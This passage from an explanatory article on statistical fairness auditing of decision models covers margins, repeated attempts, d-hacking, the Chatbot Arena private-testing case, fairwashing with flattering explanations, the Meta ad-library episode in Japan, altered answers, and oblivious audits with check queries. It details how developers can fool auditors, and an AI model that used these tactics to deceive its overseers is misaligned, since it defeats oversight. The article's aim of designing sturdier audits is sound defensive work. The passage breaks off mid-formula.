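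Making the developer prove compliance on every attribute also stops it from hiding a racial disparity by adding 133 other attributes and correcting for the number of tests. A model that breaches a limit has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that limit, however many other tests there are, so the auditor doesn't need a correction. Extra attributes only make passing harder, including for good models. A model with an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests has only a 33% chance of passing them all.

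It also falls on small employers, which may be unable to prove compliance however fair they are. And a regulator that wants to fine a firm or publicly accuse it of discrimination should need better evidence than the firm's failure to prove that it doesn't discriminate. Huang and Hooker's three verdicts address both concerns. In the running example, a measured gap of 0.064 or less is a pass, one above 0.136 is a fail, and anything in between is "insufficient information", like the "unresolved" result for small groups. A model tuned to a true gap of exactly 0.10 would get the middle verdict in about 90% of audits, which accurately describes what the auditor knows.

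All 34 Illinois insurers failed Huang and Hooker's test. They quoted drivers in mostly non-white zip codes $34 to $158 more a year than drivers in white zip codes of comparable risk. Huang and Hooker present the result as an illustration of the method, not a judgment of any insurer. The quotes were for a single driver profile, and the industry disputes the measure of risk.

### Moving the stopping point

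One objection is that a margin only changes the number at which developers stop tuning. Once they know they must show 0.064, they will tune to 0.064, or slightly below to be safe. They will be as close to the effective limit as before, and a pass will be no better evidence of good intentions.

Even so, the models themselves will be different. If a developer tunes to a true gap of 0.064, 18 more people from group B get places than if it had stopped at 0.10. The auditor also learns more. Suppose all true gaps around the limit seemed about equally likely before the audit. A model that just passes without a margin, with a measured gap of 0.10, then has an even chance of having a true gap above the limit. For a model that just passes with the margin, at 0.064, that chance is about 5%.

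More than 5% of approved models can be in breach, because that share depends on what kinds of models developers submit. Suppose 900 of 1,000 models have a true gap of 0.11, which breaches the limit, and the other 100 have a gap of 0.05. Without a margin, about 390 would pass, and 75% of those would be in breach. With the margin, about 90 would pass, and 18% of those would be in breach. The margin greatly reduces the problem, but a regulator shouldn't tell the public that 95% of approved models comply. The 5% also applies only to a single attempt, so a developer who can keep retesting has a better chance of getting a bad model through.

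A rule-maker might wonder why it shouldn't simply set the limit at 0.064 and forget about margins. A fixed limit would be too lax for a developer with 100 people in the smaller group and needlessly strict for one with 100,000 in each, who could prove compliance by showing 0.096. (Penalties that rise gradually with the gap would make the exact cutoff less important.)

### Allowing for drift after release

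The sampling margin covers the difference between the audit set and the population it came from, but not changes in that population after the audit. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) gives an example from income prediction in US states, where reusing a model trained on 2014 data in 2018 could increase its parity gap as well as its errors. The paper derives bounds on how much a disparity can grow if the population changes by a limited amount.

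Some changes in the population don't affect the gap between groups. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) considers a model that selects 80% of one group and 40% of another. As the second group's share of the population grows, the overall selection rate falls from 80% towards 40%. The gap between the groups stays at 40 points, provided that the mix of people within each group stays the same and the model keeps its threshold.

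However, a change in the mix of applicants on one attribute can create a gap in another. In the four-cell example, men's 60–40 advantage in group A offset women's 60–40 advantage in group B. If 70% of both male and female applicants came from group A, the model would select 54% of men and 46% of women. The gap would rise from 0 to 0.08 without any change to the model.

An auditor who has an idea of how the mix might change can include this in the test. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) describes a Seldonian method for this by Giguere and colleagues. The user enters the group proportions expected after release, or a range for each. The algorithm calculates a high-confidence upper bound on unfairness for that future population and releases the model only if the bound is acceptable. In the four-cell example, an auditor who expected group A's share to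 be between 50% and 70% would test the model at 70%, the worst case. The method doesn't account for changes within a group, such as when a new recruitment campaign attracts stronger applicants from group A alone.

For changes of that kind, the rule-maker can add an allowance based on experience. If the gaps of similar models have grown by up to 0.02 in a year, a model approved for a year would need a measured gap of at most 0.10 − 0.036 − 0.02 = 0.044. The developer in the 800-place example would then make 78 swaps instead of 68 and lose another 735 points. The allowance should be based on changes in the true gap. Two audits of an unchanged model, with 1,000 people per group in each, typically differ by about 0.03 by chance, so using the raw differences between past audits would count sampling error twice. A larger audit set reduces the sampling margin but not the allowance for drift. The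 rule-maker can reduce that allowance only by approving models for a shorter time.

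## Controlling the test data and the number of attempts

The margin's 5% chance of error applies when one model is tested once on a random sample of the people it will be used on. Many developers train dozens of models, test all of them and choose the test data themselves. A developer who does this can pass the test with a model whose gap among real applicants is well over the limit.

### D-hacking

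One way this happens is d-hacking, short for discrimination hacking, a term Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) introduced in *D-Hacking*. It means selecting a model because it looks fair on one sample when the result does not carry over to others. Unlike fairness hacking, it involves searching among models rather than among measures or attributes. A developer can do it unknowingly by training many models and keeping the one with the smallest measured gap, because that gap is small partly by chance.

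They demonstrated this with 2,754 Boston mortgage applications and 1,000 German credit records. They split each data set at random ten times, using 80% for training and 20% for testing. For each split, they trained four types of model to give men and women favourable predictions at similar rates. The table shows the parity gaps on the test data, first averaged over all ten splits and then on the single split where logistic regression, a simple and common type of model, looked best.

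| Model type | Boston, average | Boston, selected split | German, average | German, selected split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.08% | 6.74% | 9.22% | 0.80% |
| Decision tree | 10.61% | 12.79% | 8.92% | 6.27% |
| Random forest | 9.47% | 10.92% | 8.59% | 3.59% |
| Support vector machine | 9.01% | 8.40% | 8.13% | 5.01% |

Logistic regression had the largest average gap on both data sets, but the smallest gap on the selected splits. A lender that preferred it for other reasons could report one split and call it the fairest of the four models. Accuracy would not reveal the selection, since the Boston model was 92.56% accurate on the selected split and 92.27% on average. More complex models were no less vulnerable to this kind of selection. One neural network had an average gap of 10.78% on the Boston data, the largest of four, but a gap of only 0.69% on its best split.

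The German result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the four averages barely differ and each test set had only 200 people. If half of them were women, a model that treated the sexes alike and approved 70% of everyone would typically show a gap of about 5 points by chance. The drop from 20.08% to 6.74% in Boston is probably too large to come from test error alone. Each split also involved training a new model, and some of those models may really have been fairer. Black and colleagues did not retest the selected models on new data, so the experiment shows how easily a developer could report a misleading figure, but not how large the gap would be after release.

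### Training runs that differ only by chance

A newer experiment separates differences between models from errors in the test. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) trained the same speech recognition model six times, changing only the random seed, which sets chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. On recordings like those in the training data, the six versions' overall error rates differed by no more than 0.04 percentage points. On a different set of recordings, the error rate for Black speakers, the group the model served worst, varied by 4.68 points. The usual confidence interval for one version, which reflects only the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide.

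A larger test set would not remove this variation between seeds. When the researchers expanded their test of accents from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the confidence interval became nine times narrower, but the spread between seeds hardly changed. More varied training data reduced the effect of the seed but did not eliminate it. The study covers one family of models, in English, and its six runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

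Changing the random seed doesn't always change the results. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) used 20 seeds to test a fairness adjustment to an early-warning system's output, and every result by gender and residency stayed the same. The group counts in the data determined which group the method favoured, so little depended on the seed.

A developer who picks the fairest of six runs has not necessarily d-hacked. If the runs really differ, the developer has found a better model for the people in the test, which is what regulators want. The result becomes misleading if the developer presents that run as typical of the training method, or retrains the model later and keeps quoting the old fairness figure. A retrained model needs a new test even if the developer changed nothing on purpose.

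A developer comparing training methods should average results over many splits of the data. *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (2026) describes a procedure that repeatedly resamples the data, trains a model to the required level of fairness and measures its fairness on a separate validation set. This shows how often the method misses the target, and by how much. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (2025) provides statistical theory for such averages. An auditor judging one finished model needs only new data, because the model stays fixed.

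### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model's true gap is 0.12, the limit is 0.10 and the rule has no margin. With 1,000 people per group, the standard error is about 0.022, as in the earlier example. The model passes if the measured gap is at least 0.02 too low, which happens in about 18% of tests. If the developer can test 20 such models, each on a new random sample, the chance that at least one passes is

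$$1-(1-0.18)^{20}\approx 0.98$$

The lowest of the 20 results would typically be about 0.08. The developer could report that figure truthfully, and a reader who did not know about the other 19 would think the model was comfortably within the limit.

The ordinary margin helps but isn't enough when there are many attempts. If the measured gap must be 0.064 or less, a model with a true gap of 0.12 passes a single test about 0.5% of the time, but the chance that at least one of 20 such models passes is about 10%. For models exactly on the limit, the chance of at least one pass rises from 5% with one model to 64% with 20. To bring it back to 5%, the auditor can recalculate the margin using a Bonferroni correction for the number of attempts.

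| Attempts allowed | Chance that a model on the limit passes at least once with the ordinary margin | Corrected margin | Highest measured gap that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.036 | 0.064 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.051 | 0.049 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.061 | 0.039 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.072 | 0.028 |

Repeated attempts require this correction because the developer needs to pass only once, whereas an audit of several attributes did not need it because the model had to pass every test. The margin grows slowly with the number of attempts, so an auditor can allow a few extra ones but has to know how many there were.

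Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by users' votes, let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the best score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 versions that Meta tested privately in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. To see how much extra attempts could raise a score, they submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

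Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised, and they disclosed this. The website measures users' preferences, so the experiment provides no evidence about fairness gaps. But it shows that an extra attempt can improve a published result even when the model is identical.

### Candidates that share a test set

The 98% figure assumes a new sample for every attempt. If all 20 models share one test set, an unusual sample affects them all in a similar way. The chance that at least one passes depends on how often the models make the same decisions. If they agree on about 76% of applicants, the chance is roughly 70%. It falls to 37% if they agree on 95%, and to 18%, the same as for a single test, if all their decisions are identical.

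Real models often agree more than their accuracy would suggest. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, while 62% would have been expected if their mistakes were independent. The Bonferroni correction remains valid for a shared test set, but it is stricter than necessary when the models are similar.

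These calculations assume that the developer chooses all the candidates before seeing any results. The error can be much larger if the developer uses earlier results to choose later candidates. Suppose a developer makes 20 arbitrary changes to a model, none of which affects the true gap, and measures each one separately. By chance, about half will lower the measured gap. If the developer combines those and discards the rest, the lucky errors add up. According to Mania and colleagues, the possible error with *k* attempts on *n* cases grows like √(log *k*/*n*) when the developer chooses the models in advance, but can grow like √(*k*/*n*) when the developer adapts them to earlier results. Ignoring constants, the second is 2.6 times the first for 20 attempts and 4.7 times for 100.

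In practice, reusing test data has often done less damage. Researchers who built new test sets for two standard image benchmarks found little or no overfitting from nearly a decade of reuse. But they were studying accuracy, and one of the original test sets had 50,000 images. Mania and colleagues calculate that with a test set of that size, someone could test 257,397 models chosen in advance and still have a 95% chance that every measured accuracy was within one percentage point of the true value. A fairness audit with 1,000 people per group can safely reuse its data far fewer times, and a developer near the limit may need to shift the result by only a point or two to meet it.

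The auditor can prevent most adaptation by saying only whether a model passed. In their proof, Mania and colleagues count the models a developer might submit after each possible history of results. An exact error count on 1,000 cases can take 1,001 values, so there are up to 1,001 possible second models and about a million possible third ones. If the auditor reports only "fail" until a model passes, there is one possible history at each stage. The developer could then have listed all its candidates in advance, so the corrected margins in the table still apply. However, the developer does not learn how far its model exceeded the limit and has to diagnose the problem on its own data.

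### Data that flatter a model

A developer can also get a misleading pass on the first attempt by choosing favourable test data. In an earlier example, the developer did this by adding 167 well-qualified people from group B, which made the group visibly larger. A subtler method keeps the right number of people from each group but changes their mix of qualifications. Suppose a model selects 60% of graduates and 20% of everyone else, whatever their group. Among real applicants, 75% of group A and 25% of group B are graduates, so the selection rates are 50% and 30%. If half of the people from B in the test data are graduates, B's measured rate is 40% and the impact ratio rises from 0.60 to 0.80.

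For this reason, Raghavan and Kim argue that test data must represent the applicants in every respect that matters to the model. An auditor who knows the true share of graduates among applicants can weight the people in the test data to match it. But weighting corrects only the attributes the auditor thinks of, and the vendor may have selected for another, such as work experience. Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025) found in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* that samples submitted by companies can look representative and still mislead, and that larger samples are the best protection.

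Leaving cases out can have the same effect. *Position* (2026) warns that many audits of generative models drop refused requests or treat them as missing data. Suppose a chatbot refuses 10 of 100 requests from group A and 40 of 100 from group B, and gives a good answer to 90% of the rest in each group. An audit of the answers alone finds no difference, although 81 requests from A and only 54 from B got a good answer.

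A small sample also makes a violation harder to detect, which helps the vendor unless the rule requires the vendor to prove compliance. With 40 people per group, selection rates of 50% and 30% would not differ significantly at the 5% level.

A vendor can also test in a different place or year. In the graduate example, half of group B in another city may really be graduates, so an honest test there would give a ratio of 0.80. Black and colleagues measured how gaps changed between places. They trained and tested mortgage models on Suffolk County, which includes Boston, then applied them to more rural parts of Greater Boston. They did the same with models that predict income, training and testing them on California and then applying them to Tennessee.

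| Model type | Suffolk County | More rural area | California | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8.69% | 30.63% | 3.52% | 9.66% |
| Decision tree | 6.81% | 12.07% | 7.83% | 10.22% |
| Random forest | 1.02% | 5.94% | 8.81% | 12.74% |
| Support vector machine | 1.12% | 2.68% | 3.26% | 11.48% |

All eight gaps grew, and in both cases the model with the smallest gap in the original location did not have the smallest in the new one. The accuracy of the logistic regression mortgage model rose from 82% to 92% while its gap more than tripled, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the problem. The Boston figures are uncertain because they come from a small data set. The income figures are based on about 9,800 people in California and 3,400 in Tennessee, and the largest increases are probably too big to be sampling error. In an earlier study of census data that Black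 and colleagues cite, however, moving a model to another state could make it either more or less fair.

Raghavan and Kim point out that when a vendor sells one model to many employers, there may be no useful model that passes everywhere. An approval should therefore name the places, jobs and period that the test data represent.

### Who supplies the test data

Raghavan and Kim explain that a regulator could not test every hiring model on one large, representative data set, because the test data must contain exactly the information that a model takes as input. A model that scores video interviews needs videos, and one that scores a questionnaire needs answers to that questionnaire. The regulator would have to collect new data for each firm or model, which may be too expensive or impossible.

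The auditor can instead draw the sample from the firm's own records. The firm keeps a complete list of applicants, including those who were rejected or dropped out, and the auditor selects people from it at random after the firm has finalised the model. The firm has to collect little extra data, but the auditor needs access to personal information. A firm could still remove people before handing over the list, so the auditor should compare the total with an independent count, such as the number of applications logged by the firm's recruitment website.

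Black and colleagues favour a further option, "discrimination stress-testing", for industries that a regulator already supervises. Earlier work on fair lending proposed this method, in which the regulator applies a lender's model to a hypothetical population that the lender has not seen. The idea comes from bank stress tests, whose scenarios regulators often keep secret beforehand. It probably suits mortgages better than video interviews, because inputs vary less between lenders than between video-interview companies, and a regulator can more easily invent a realistic loan application than a realistic video. The results would depend on how closely the invented population resembled real borrowers.

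Medical regulators already expect some separation between training and test data. Under US Food and Drug Administration guidance on devices that use AI, as summarised by the law firm King & Spalding, test data should be independent of the training and tuning data, represent the intended patients, and generally come from several sites that supplied no training data. Using different sites makes it harder for a device to pass by exploiting quirks of one hospital, but it does not control how many devices the manufacturer tried.

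### Logging attempts and registering the test

Black and colleagues suggest requiring developers to record the analyses they ran before choosing a model and data set, and to report exploratory work separately from the final test. An outsider can't easily check such a log, because a developer can run tests on its own computers and leave them out. A log that the auditor keeps of every model scored on the audit set is more reliable, and it contains everything needed to correct the margin. If a developer tries 1,000 models on its own data but submits only one to a fresh random sample, the ordinary 5% still applies.

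Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena publish every score permanently and limit each company to a fixed number of private versions, for example three at a time. An auditor could adopt both rules. Publishing failures might discourage firms from submitting experimental models, but firms can test those on their own data.

Advance registration means depositing a description of the test before running it. Besides the measures and groups, the developer should register the source of the sample, the dates it covers, the exclusions, the number of attempts and what happens after a failure. Black and colleagues acknowledge that registration has important limitations when researchers work with existing data. A developer that already holds the data can run the analysis privately and register it after seeing the result. To prevent this, the auditor can register a test on people who have not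 applied yet, such as everyone who applies in the next three months, though this means waiting three months for the data.

### Using the final test set once

The safest rule is to use each final test set for one model and then retire it. If the model fails, the developer changes it and the auditor draws a new sample. Thomas and colleagues' training method also relies on testing a candidate on data that played no part in choosing it.

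This can use up data quickly. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 people per group and wants to allow two attempts with a total error of 5%. Splitting the data into two single-use sets requires a margin of 0.060 for each attempt. Using the whole set twice, and telling the developer only whether the first model passed, requires a margin of 0.043. When data are scarce, allowing a few pass-or-fail attempts on the same set is therefore a reasonable alternative. The auditor should fix the number of attempts in advance and retire the set once the developer has used them all.

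Keeping the test set secret isn't enough. Black and colleagues cite research in which many models overfitted to a test set their developers had never seen, and suggest using several hidden sets or replacing them regularly. With chatbots, an attempt can also reveal the questions, because the company running the model receives them. When Singh and colleagues increased their private versions on Chatbot Arena from one to three, the share of test prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, when they raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a closely related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. An auditor measuring dangerous answers should assume that a developer has seen any question sent to its servers.

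### Checking results on live data

Even a well-run test before release relies on data about past people or a guess about future ones. The remaining check is to measure the model's decisions about real applicants, as was done for housing ads under the Meta settlement. Black and colleagues want vendors with widely differing customers to provide a tool that lets non-experts test the model on their own data. If the measure requires true outcomes, the tool should help users label a small number of cases. A parity test doesn't require outcomes, so an employer can run one as soon as it has enough applicants.

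Collecting enough data may take months. An employer with 250 applicants per group each month needs four months to reach 1,000 per group, and any harm in the meantime will already have happened. Frequent checks also make false alarms more likely. If a model is exactly at the limit and an auditor tests it every month, with a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a breach each time, the chance of at least one false report in a year is about 46%. The auditor can correct for the 12 tests in the same way as for 12 attempts by a developer.

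Live results also help to show whether the original test was misleading. With 1,000 people per group in both tests, the live gap has to exceed the earlier one by about 0.05 before chance is an unlikely explanation. If the gap was 0.06 before release and 0.08 afterwards, the auditor has learned little. If it rose from 0.06 to 0.13, the rise probably has another cause, which the auditor still has to find. The developer may have chosen a model that scored well by luck or test data that made the gap look small, or the applicants may have changed after an honest test. The log of attempts and the registered sample help to tell these explanations apart.

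## Checking that the evidence describes the model in use

An auditor with a random sample, a proper margin and a log of attempts still usually depends on the developer for access to the model. The developer may supply an explanation of how the model works, a file of its answers, or a connection for sending it cases. Any of these may reflect a different model from the one that makes decisions about real people.

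### Explanations that look fairer than the model

Many models are too complex for a person to follow, so developers often explain them with a simpler model that imitates their decisions. The simpler model might be a rule list, a short series of if–then rules. The simpler model's fidelity is the share of cases on which it agrees with the complex model.

*Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) defined its title term as "promoting the false perception that a machine learning model respects some ethical values". The researchers considered a company that fears an audit and shows the auditor a simple model that closely matches the real one but has a smaller parity gap. They noted that European data protection law requires explanations for some important automated decisions but does not specify what makes an explanation valid. In tests on US census and criminal records, they found rule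 lists that closely matched unfair models but looked considerably fairer.

The 800-place example shows why high fidelity is weak evidence of fairness. The untuned model selects 500 of 1,000 people from group A and 300 of 1,000 from group B, a gap of 0.20. An explanation with 95% fidelity gets 100 of these 2,000 decisions wrong. Suppose it wrongly shows 50 people from A as rejected and 50 from B as selected. The explanation then appears to select 450 and 350, and its gap is 0.10. If the same number of errors ran the other way, its gap would be 0.30. In general,

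$$\left|\text{gap of explanation}-\text{gap of model}\right|\le(1-\text{fidelity})\times\frac{\text{all cases}}{\text{cases in the smaller group}}$$

The explanation's gap can be wrong by up to 0.10 when the groups are the same size and fidelity is 95%. If only 200 of the 2,000 people belonged to group B, it could be wrong by up to 0.50.

Many simple models can imitate a complex model with the same fidelity because the complex model's inputs carry overlapping information. One rule list might use an applicant's postcode and another their university, and the two might agree on most applicants but differ on borderline cases. Statisticians call a set of models that perform almost equally well a Rashomon set. If the models in the set have different parity gaps, a developer can pick the one that looks fairest.

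In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues measured how much room this leaves. They trained three types of complex model on four data sets and looked for simple explanations that were less than half as unfair as the model. They repeated the search for four fairness measures, including the parity gap. The last column gives the fidelity that the explanations exceeded for every combination of model type and fairness measure.

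| Prediction | Groups compared | Parity gap of the complex models | Fidelity of explanations less than half as unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 0.16–0.17 | Over 92% |
| Subscribing to a bank deposit | Age | 0.09–0.10 | Over 96% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS data) | Race | 0.24–0.28 | Over 81% |
| Defaulting on a credit card | Sex | 0.03 | Over 90% |

The last row matters least because its models had only a small gap for the explanations to hide. The misleading explanations were nearly as faithful as explanations built without a fairness constraint, so an auditor could not have identified them by their fidelity.

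Testing an explanation on new people doesn't solve the problem. Aïvodji and colleagues built each explanation on one group of people, checked it on another, and found similar combinations of fidelity and apparent fairness. The explanations also fit other types of model. One matched a neural network's income predictions 95% of the time and those of three other types of model 93–95% of the time. A company could therefore update its model and keep using the same misleading explanation.

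An auditor who has the complex model's decisions can calculate the gap from those instead of from the explanation, which gives 0.20 in the example. The auditor can also count the explanation's errors separately for each group. Errors that all favour one group are suspicious, although this can happen honestly if the developer had little data on that group. Aïvodji and colleagues suggest calculating the range of unfairness among explanations of a given fidelity. If the range is wide, as it was for the income data, the auditor can learn little about the model's fairness from the explanation the developer chose.

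### Searching for a convenient explanation

A developer can also choose a model for the explanation it produces. *X Hacking* (2024) studies this using SHAP, a popular method that divides the credit for each prediction among the model's inputs. In X-hacking, an analyst tries many defensible models and keeps one whose explanation supports the conclusion they wanted. The paper used standard software to train many models automatically on familiar data sets. In one case, several models reversed the apparent effect of height on the prediction.

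Unlike in fairwashing, the explanation of the chosen model may be accurate. It misleads because the auditor doesn't know that equally good models would have given different explanations. To find this out, the auditor can check the log of attempts and ask for explanations of several models with similar accuracy. *X Hacking* notes that simply picking from a set of models may not produce the desired explanation in a reasonable time.

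Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that any method that explains a model only from its inputs and outputs will give identical explanations for some fair model and some unfair one. Their proof sketch uses a system that behaves like the fair model on the auditor's cases and like the unfair model on all other cases. They conclude that these methods can never certify that a model reasons fairly.

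This argument depends on the system being able to distinguish the auditor's cases from ordinary ones. It often can when the auditor uses SHAP or a similar method called LIME, because both probe a model with artificial cases. Popoola and Sheppard cite a 2020 demonstration by Slack and colleagues in which both methods gave innocent-looking explanations of discriminatory models. The argument is much weaker if the auditor sends realistic applications through the channel that real applicants use.

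The survey is also inconsistent about a 2020 paper by Anders and colleagues. The survey's introduction credits them with an impossibility proof, but a later passage says they gave specific constructions, not a universal theorem. It adds that auditing explanations can still be useful in practice, though no such method can offer a full guarantee.

A regulator can avoid relying on a separate explanation by requiring the firm to make its decisions with a model simple enough to read. The auditor then checks that the published rules reproduce every sampled decision, and any mismatch needs an explanation. A simple model may predict less accurately than a complex one. If the firm uses a complex model instead, the auditor can ask to inspect its internal workings, but this requires much deeper access.

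### Meta's advertisement library in Japan

In December 2025 Reuters reported, based on internal Meta documents, that Meta had improved the results it believed regulators were seeing (republished in Carrier Management, 2025). Japanese regulators were unhappy in 2024 about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. Anyone can search Meta's public Ad Library by keyword, and one document noted that the regulators were using these searches as a "simple test" of how well Meta dealt with scams.

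According to the documents, Meta staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users of the library searched for most often when looking for scam ads, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. The stated aim was to make problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". According to a later memo, staff found fewer than 100 such ads in the last week of the effort and none in its last four days. A prominent legislator said publicly that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not introduce the verification rule. Meta then added the tactic to a "general global playbook" for other countries.

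Meta told Reuters that this was not misleading, because staff removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. It also said that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in the past year. Godinot and colleagues make a stronger claim than Reuters did. They write that Meta monitored the keywords that Japanese regulators used, whereas Reuters attributed the keywords to Japanese users of the library in general.

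By this account, the library gave truthful answers, and users were spared some scams. But the searches were no longer a fair sample of the ads on the platform. Suppose scam ads appear under 1,000 search terms, and staff clean up the 50 most popular. A regulator who searches for those 50 will find no scam ads, though the other 950 terms are as bad as before. If the regulator instead draws 20 terms at random from all 1,000, on average only one will be a term that staff have cleaned up. Drawing terms at random is easy, but someone has to compile a list of terms that covers the less popular scams.

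In December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had breached EU law by failing to protect users from scam ads (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission*). The finding concerns how Meta assessed and reduced the risk, and Smalley's report does not mention the library searches. Meta can respond before the Commission makes a final decision.

### Altered answers and check queries

A dishonest developer might go further and change the model's answers to an auditor's questions. Godinot and colleagues calculate the smallest number of answers it would have to alter to bring a measured gap down to the limit:

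$$m\ge(\text{true gap}-\text{limit})\times n_{\min}$$

Here *n*<sub>min</sub> is the number of people in the audit set's smaller group. If an auditor sends 200 cases from each group and the gap is one percentage point over the limit, altering two answers is enough to bring the gap down to the limit.

The auditor can catch this with check queries, which are questions whose true answers the auditor already knows. For example, the auditor might have sent the same application earlier through the public website, as an ordinary customer. If the developer gives a different answer in the audit, the auditor knows that something is wrong. (*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) considers what an auditor can do with a second source that is imperfect.) The chance of catching at least one altered answer is

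$$1-\left(1-q\,\frac{m}{n}\right)^{k}$$

where *m* of the *n* answers are altered, *k* is the number of check queries, and *q* is their effectiveness, the chance that the developer cannot distinguish a check query from any other. With two altered answers out of 400, five check queries and an effectiveness of 80%, the chance of detection is only about 2%.

A mismatch can occur without deception. The developer may have updated the model between the two questions, and chatbots often answer the same question differently by chance. The auditor should therefore send both copies at about the same time and, for a chatbot, repeat the question often enough to learn how much its answers normally vary.

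### Hiding which answers the auditor reads

Godinot and colleagues propose an oblivious audit, in which the developer does not learn which answers the auditor reads. It takes four steps.

1. The auditor and the developer agree on a large set of cases, for example 2,000.
2. The developer runs the model on all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, a kind of fingerprint of the full table of answers. The developer can't change the table afterwards without the auditor noticing.
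3. The auditor picks 400 cases at random and retrieves their answers by a method called private information retrieval.
4. The auditor calculates the gap from the 400 answers and compares the check queries among them with their known answers.

The retrieval works by encrypting the auditor's choice. Suppose the table holds four answers, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the auditor wants the third. The auditor sends the numbers 0, 0, 1 and 0 in encrypted form. The developer's computer multiplies each answer by the matching encrypted number and adds up the results, but it can't read the encrypted numbers or the results. The total is an encrypted copy of the third answer, which only the auditor can decrypt. The developer reveals no more answers than in an ordinary audit of 400 cases, which helps protect its trade secrets.

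The method takes little computing. In tests, one retrieval from a 128-kibibyte table, which has room for about a million yes-or-no answers, took roughly a thousandth of a second. The developer also has to run the model on 2,000 cases instead of 400, but doesn't need to change or retrain it.

With five check queries at 80% effectiveness, hiding the 400 queries among 2,000 raises the chance of detection from about 2% to about 37%. The comparison is inexact because the 2% assumes the fewest changes that could bring the gap down to the limit, while the 37% assumes enough changes for the developer to pass with 95% probability. That number of changes is based on the cautious margin of Godinot and colleagues, which is 0.21 here, and fewer might be enough. The table compares this margin with other assumptions, for a true gap of 0.11 and a limit of 0.10.

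| Audit | Altered answers | Share of all answers | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer knows the 400 queries | 2 | 0.5% | 2% |
| Hidden among 2,000, gap reduced only to the limit (passes about half the time) | 10 | 0.5% | 2% |
| Hidden among 2,000, bell-curve margin (passes about 95% of the time) | 82 | 4.1% | 15% |
| Hidden among 2,000, gap reduced to zero | 110 | 5.5% | 20% |
| Hidden among 2,000, sufficient number from the cautious margin | 220 | 11% | 37% |

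The last row is impossible at this limit, because the gap reaches zero after 110 changes. It applies only if the limit is at least 0.21. For a limit of 0.10, about 15% is a more realistic figure.

The table also shows that the chance of detection depends on the share of answers the developer alters, which a larger set doesn't raise by itself. Hiding the queries helps because the developer no longer knows the gap in the auditor's sample, so it has to allow for sampling error to be reasonably sure of passing, much as an honest developer does.

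### Results on real data

Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to three data sets. They trained a model on each, set the limit at half the model's gap, and calculated how likely an auditor would be to catch a developer hiding the other half. The calculations use real data and models, but no one actually tried to deceive an auditor. The table shows four of the seven results, all with 50 check queries.

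| Data and groups | Smaller group's share | Model's gap | Detection, known queries | Detection, hidden queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 34% | 0.164 | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, gender | 19% | 0.148 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card default, gender | 40% | 0.028 | 20% | 36% |
| HateDay (hate speech), language | 8% | 0.008 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

They report that hiding the queries often roughly doubled the chance of detection. This follows largely from how they set up the comparison. The cautious margin was larger than the limit in every case, so they assumed the developer would reduce the gap to zero. Closing the whole gap requires altering about twice as large a share of answers as closing half of it. If the limit had been nine-tenths of the original gap, the same assumption would have produced a tenfold difference.

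The result for HateDay is very poor: even with the check queries hidden, an auditor would need about 5,250 of them for a 95% chance of detection. This is because the model's gap was only 0.8 percentage points, so the developer had little to hide, and because one language group is so small that changing a few answers changes its rate a lot.

A separate calculation shows how group size alone affects detection. Suppose a developer wants to hide 10 percentage points of disparity in 400 known queries. With 200 people in each group, it has to alter at least 20 answers, and five randomly placed check queries have an 18% chance of detecting the changes. If one group has only 40 people, the developer needs to alter only four answers, and the chance of detection falls to 4%.

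Godinot and colleagues recommend balancing the groups in the audit set, and the auditor should balance them in the check queries too. Hiding 10 points means altering at least 10% of the answers in one group, or dividing the changes between the two. Five check queries in each group therefore give about a 34% chance of detection, however small the smaller group is, and 20 in each give about 81%. But it is hard to find 20 known answers for a group of 40 people.

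An oblivious audit also has limits that more check queries cannot remove. The developer knows all 2,000 cases and can still alter the answers to all of them. The cases may also be unrepresentative. Godinot and colleagues describe a stronger version in which the developer's model processes encrypted questions and no agreed set is needed. This version currently takes much more computing and often requires changes to the model.

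### A model that changes after the audit

An honest audit of today's model may not apply to next month's model. Godinot and colleagues mention a 2020 study of political polarisation on Facebook, during which the platform's algorithm changed without notice. Such changes needn't be attempts to get round an audit. In Zhang and Chu's employment example, storing numbers in 8 bits was enough to move a model across a fairness limit.

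Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how far a company could widen the gap after an audit while still giving the same answer in every case the auditor checked. They prove that the possible increase is at least

$$\frac{N-B}{s}$$

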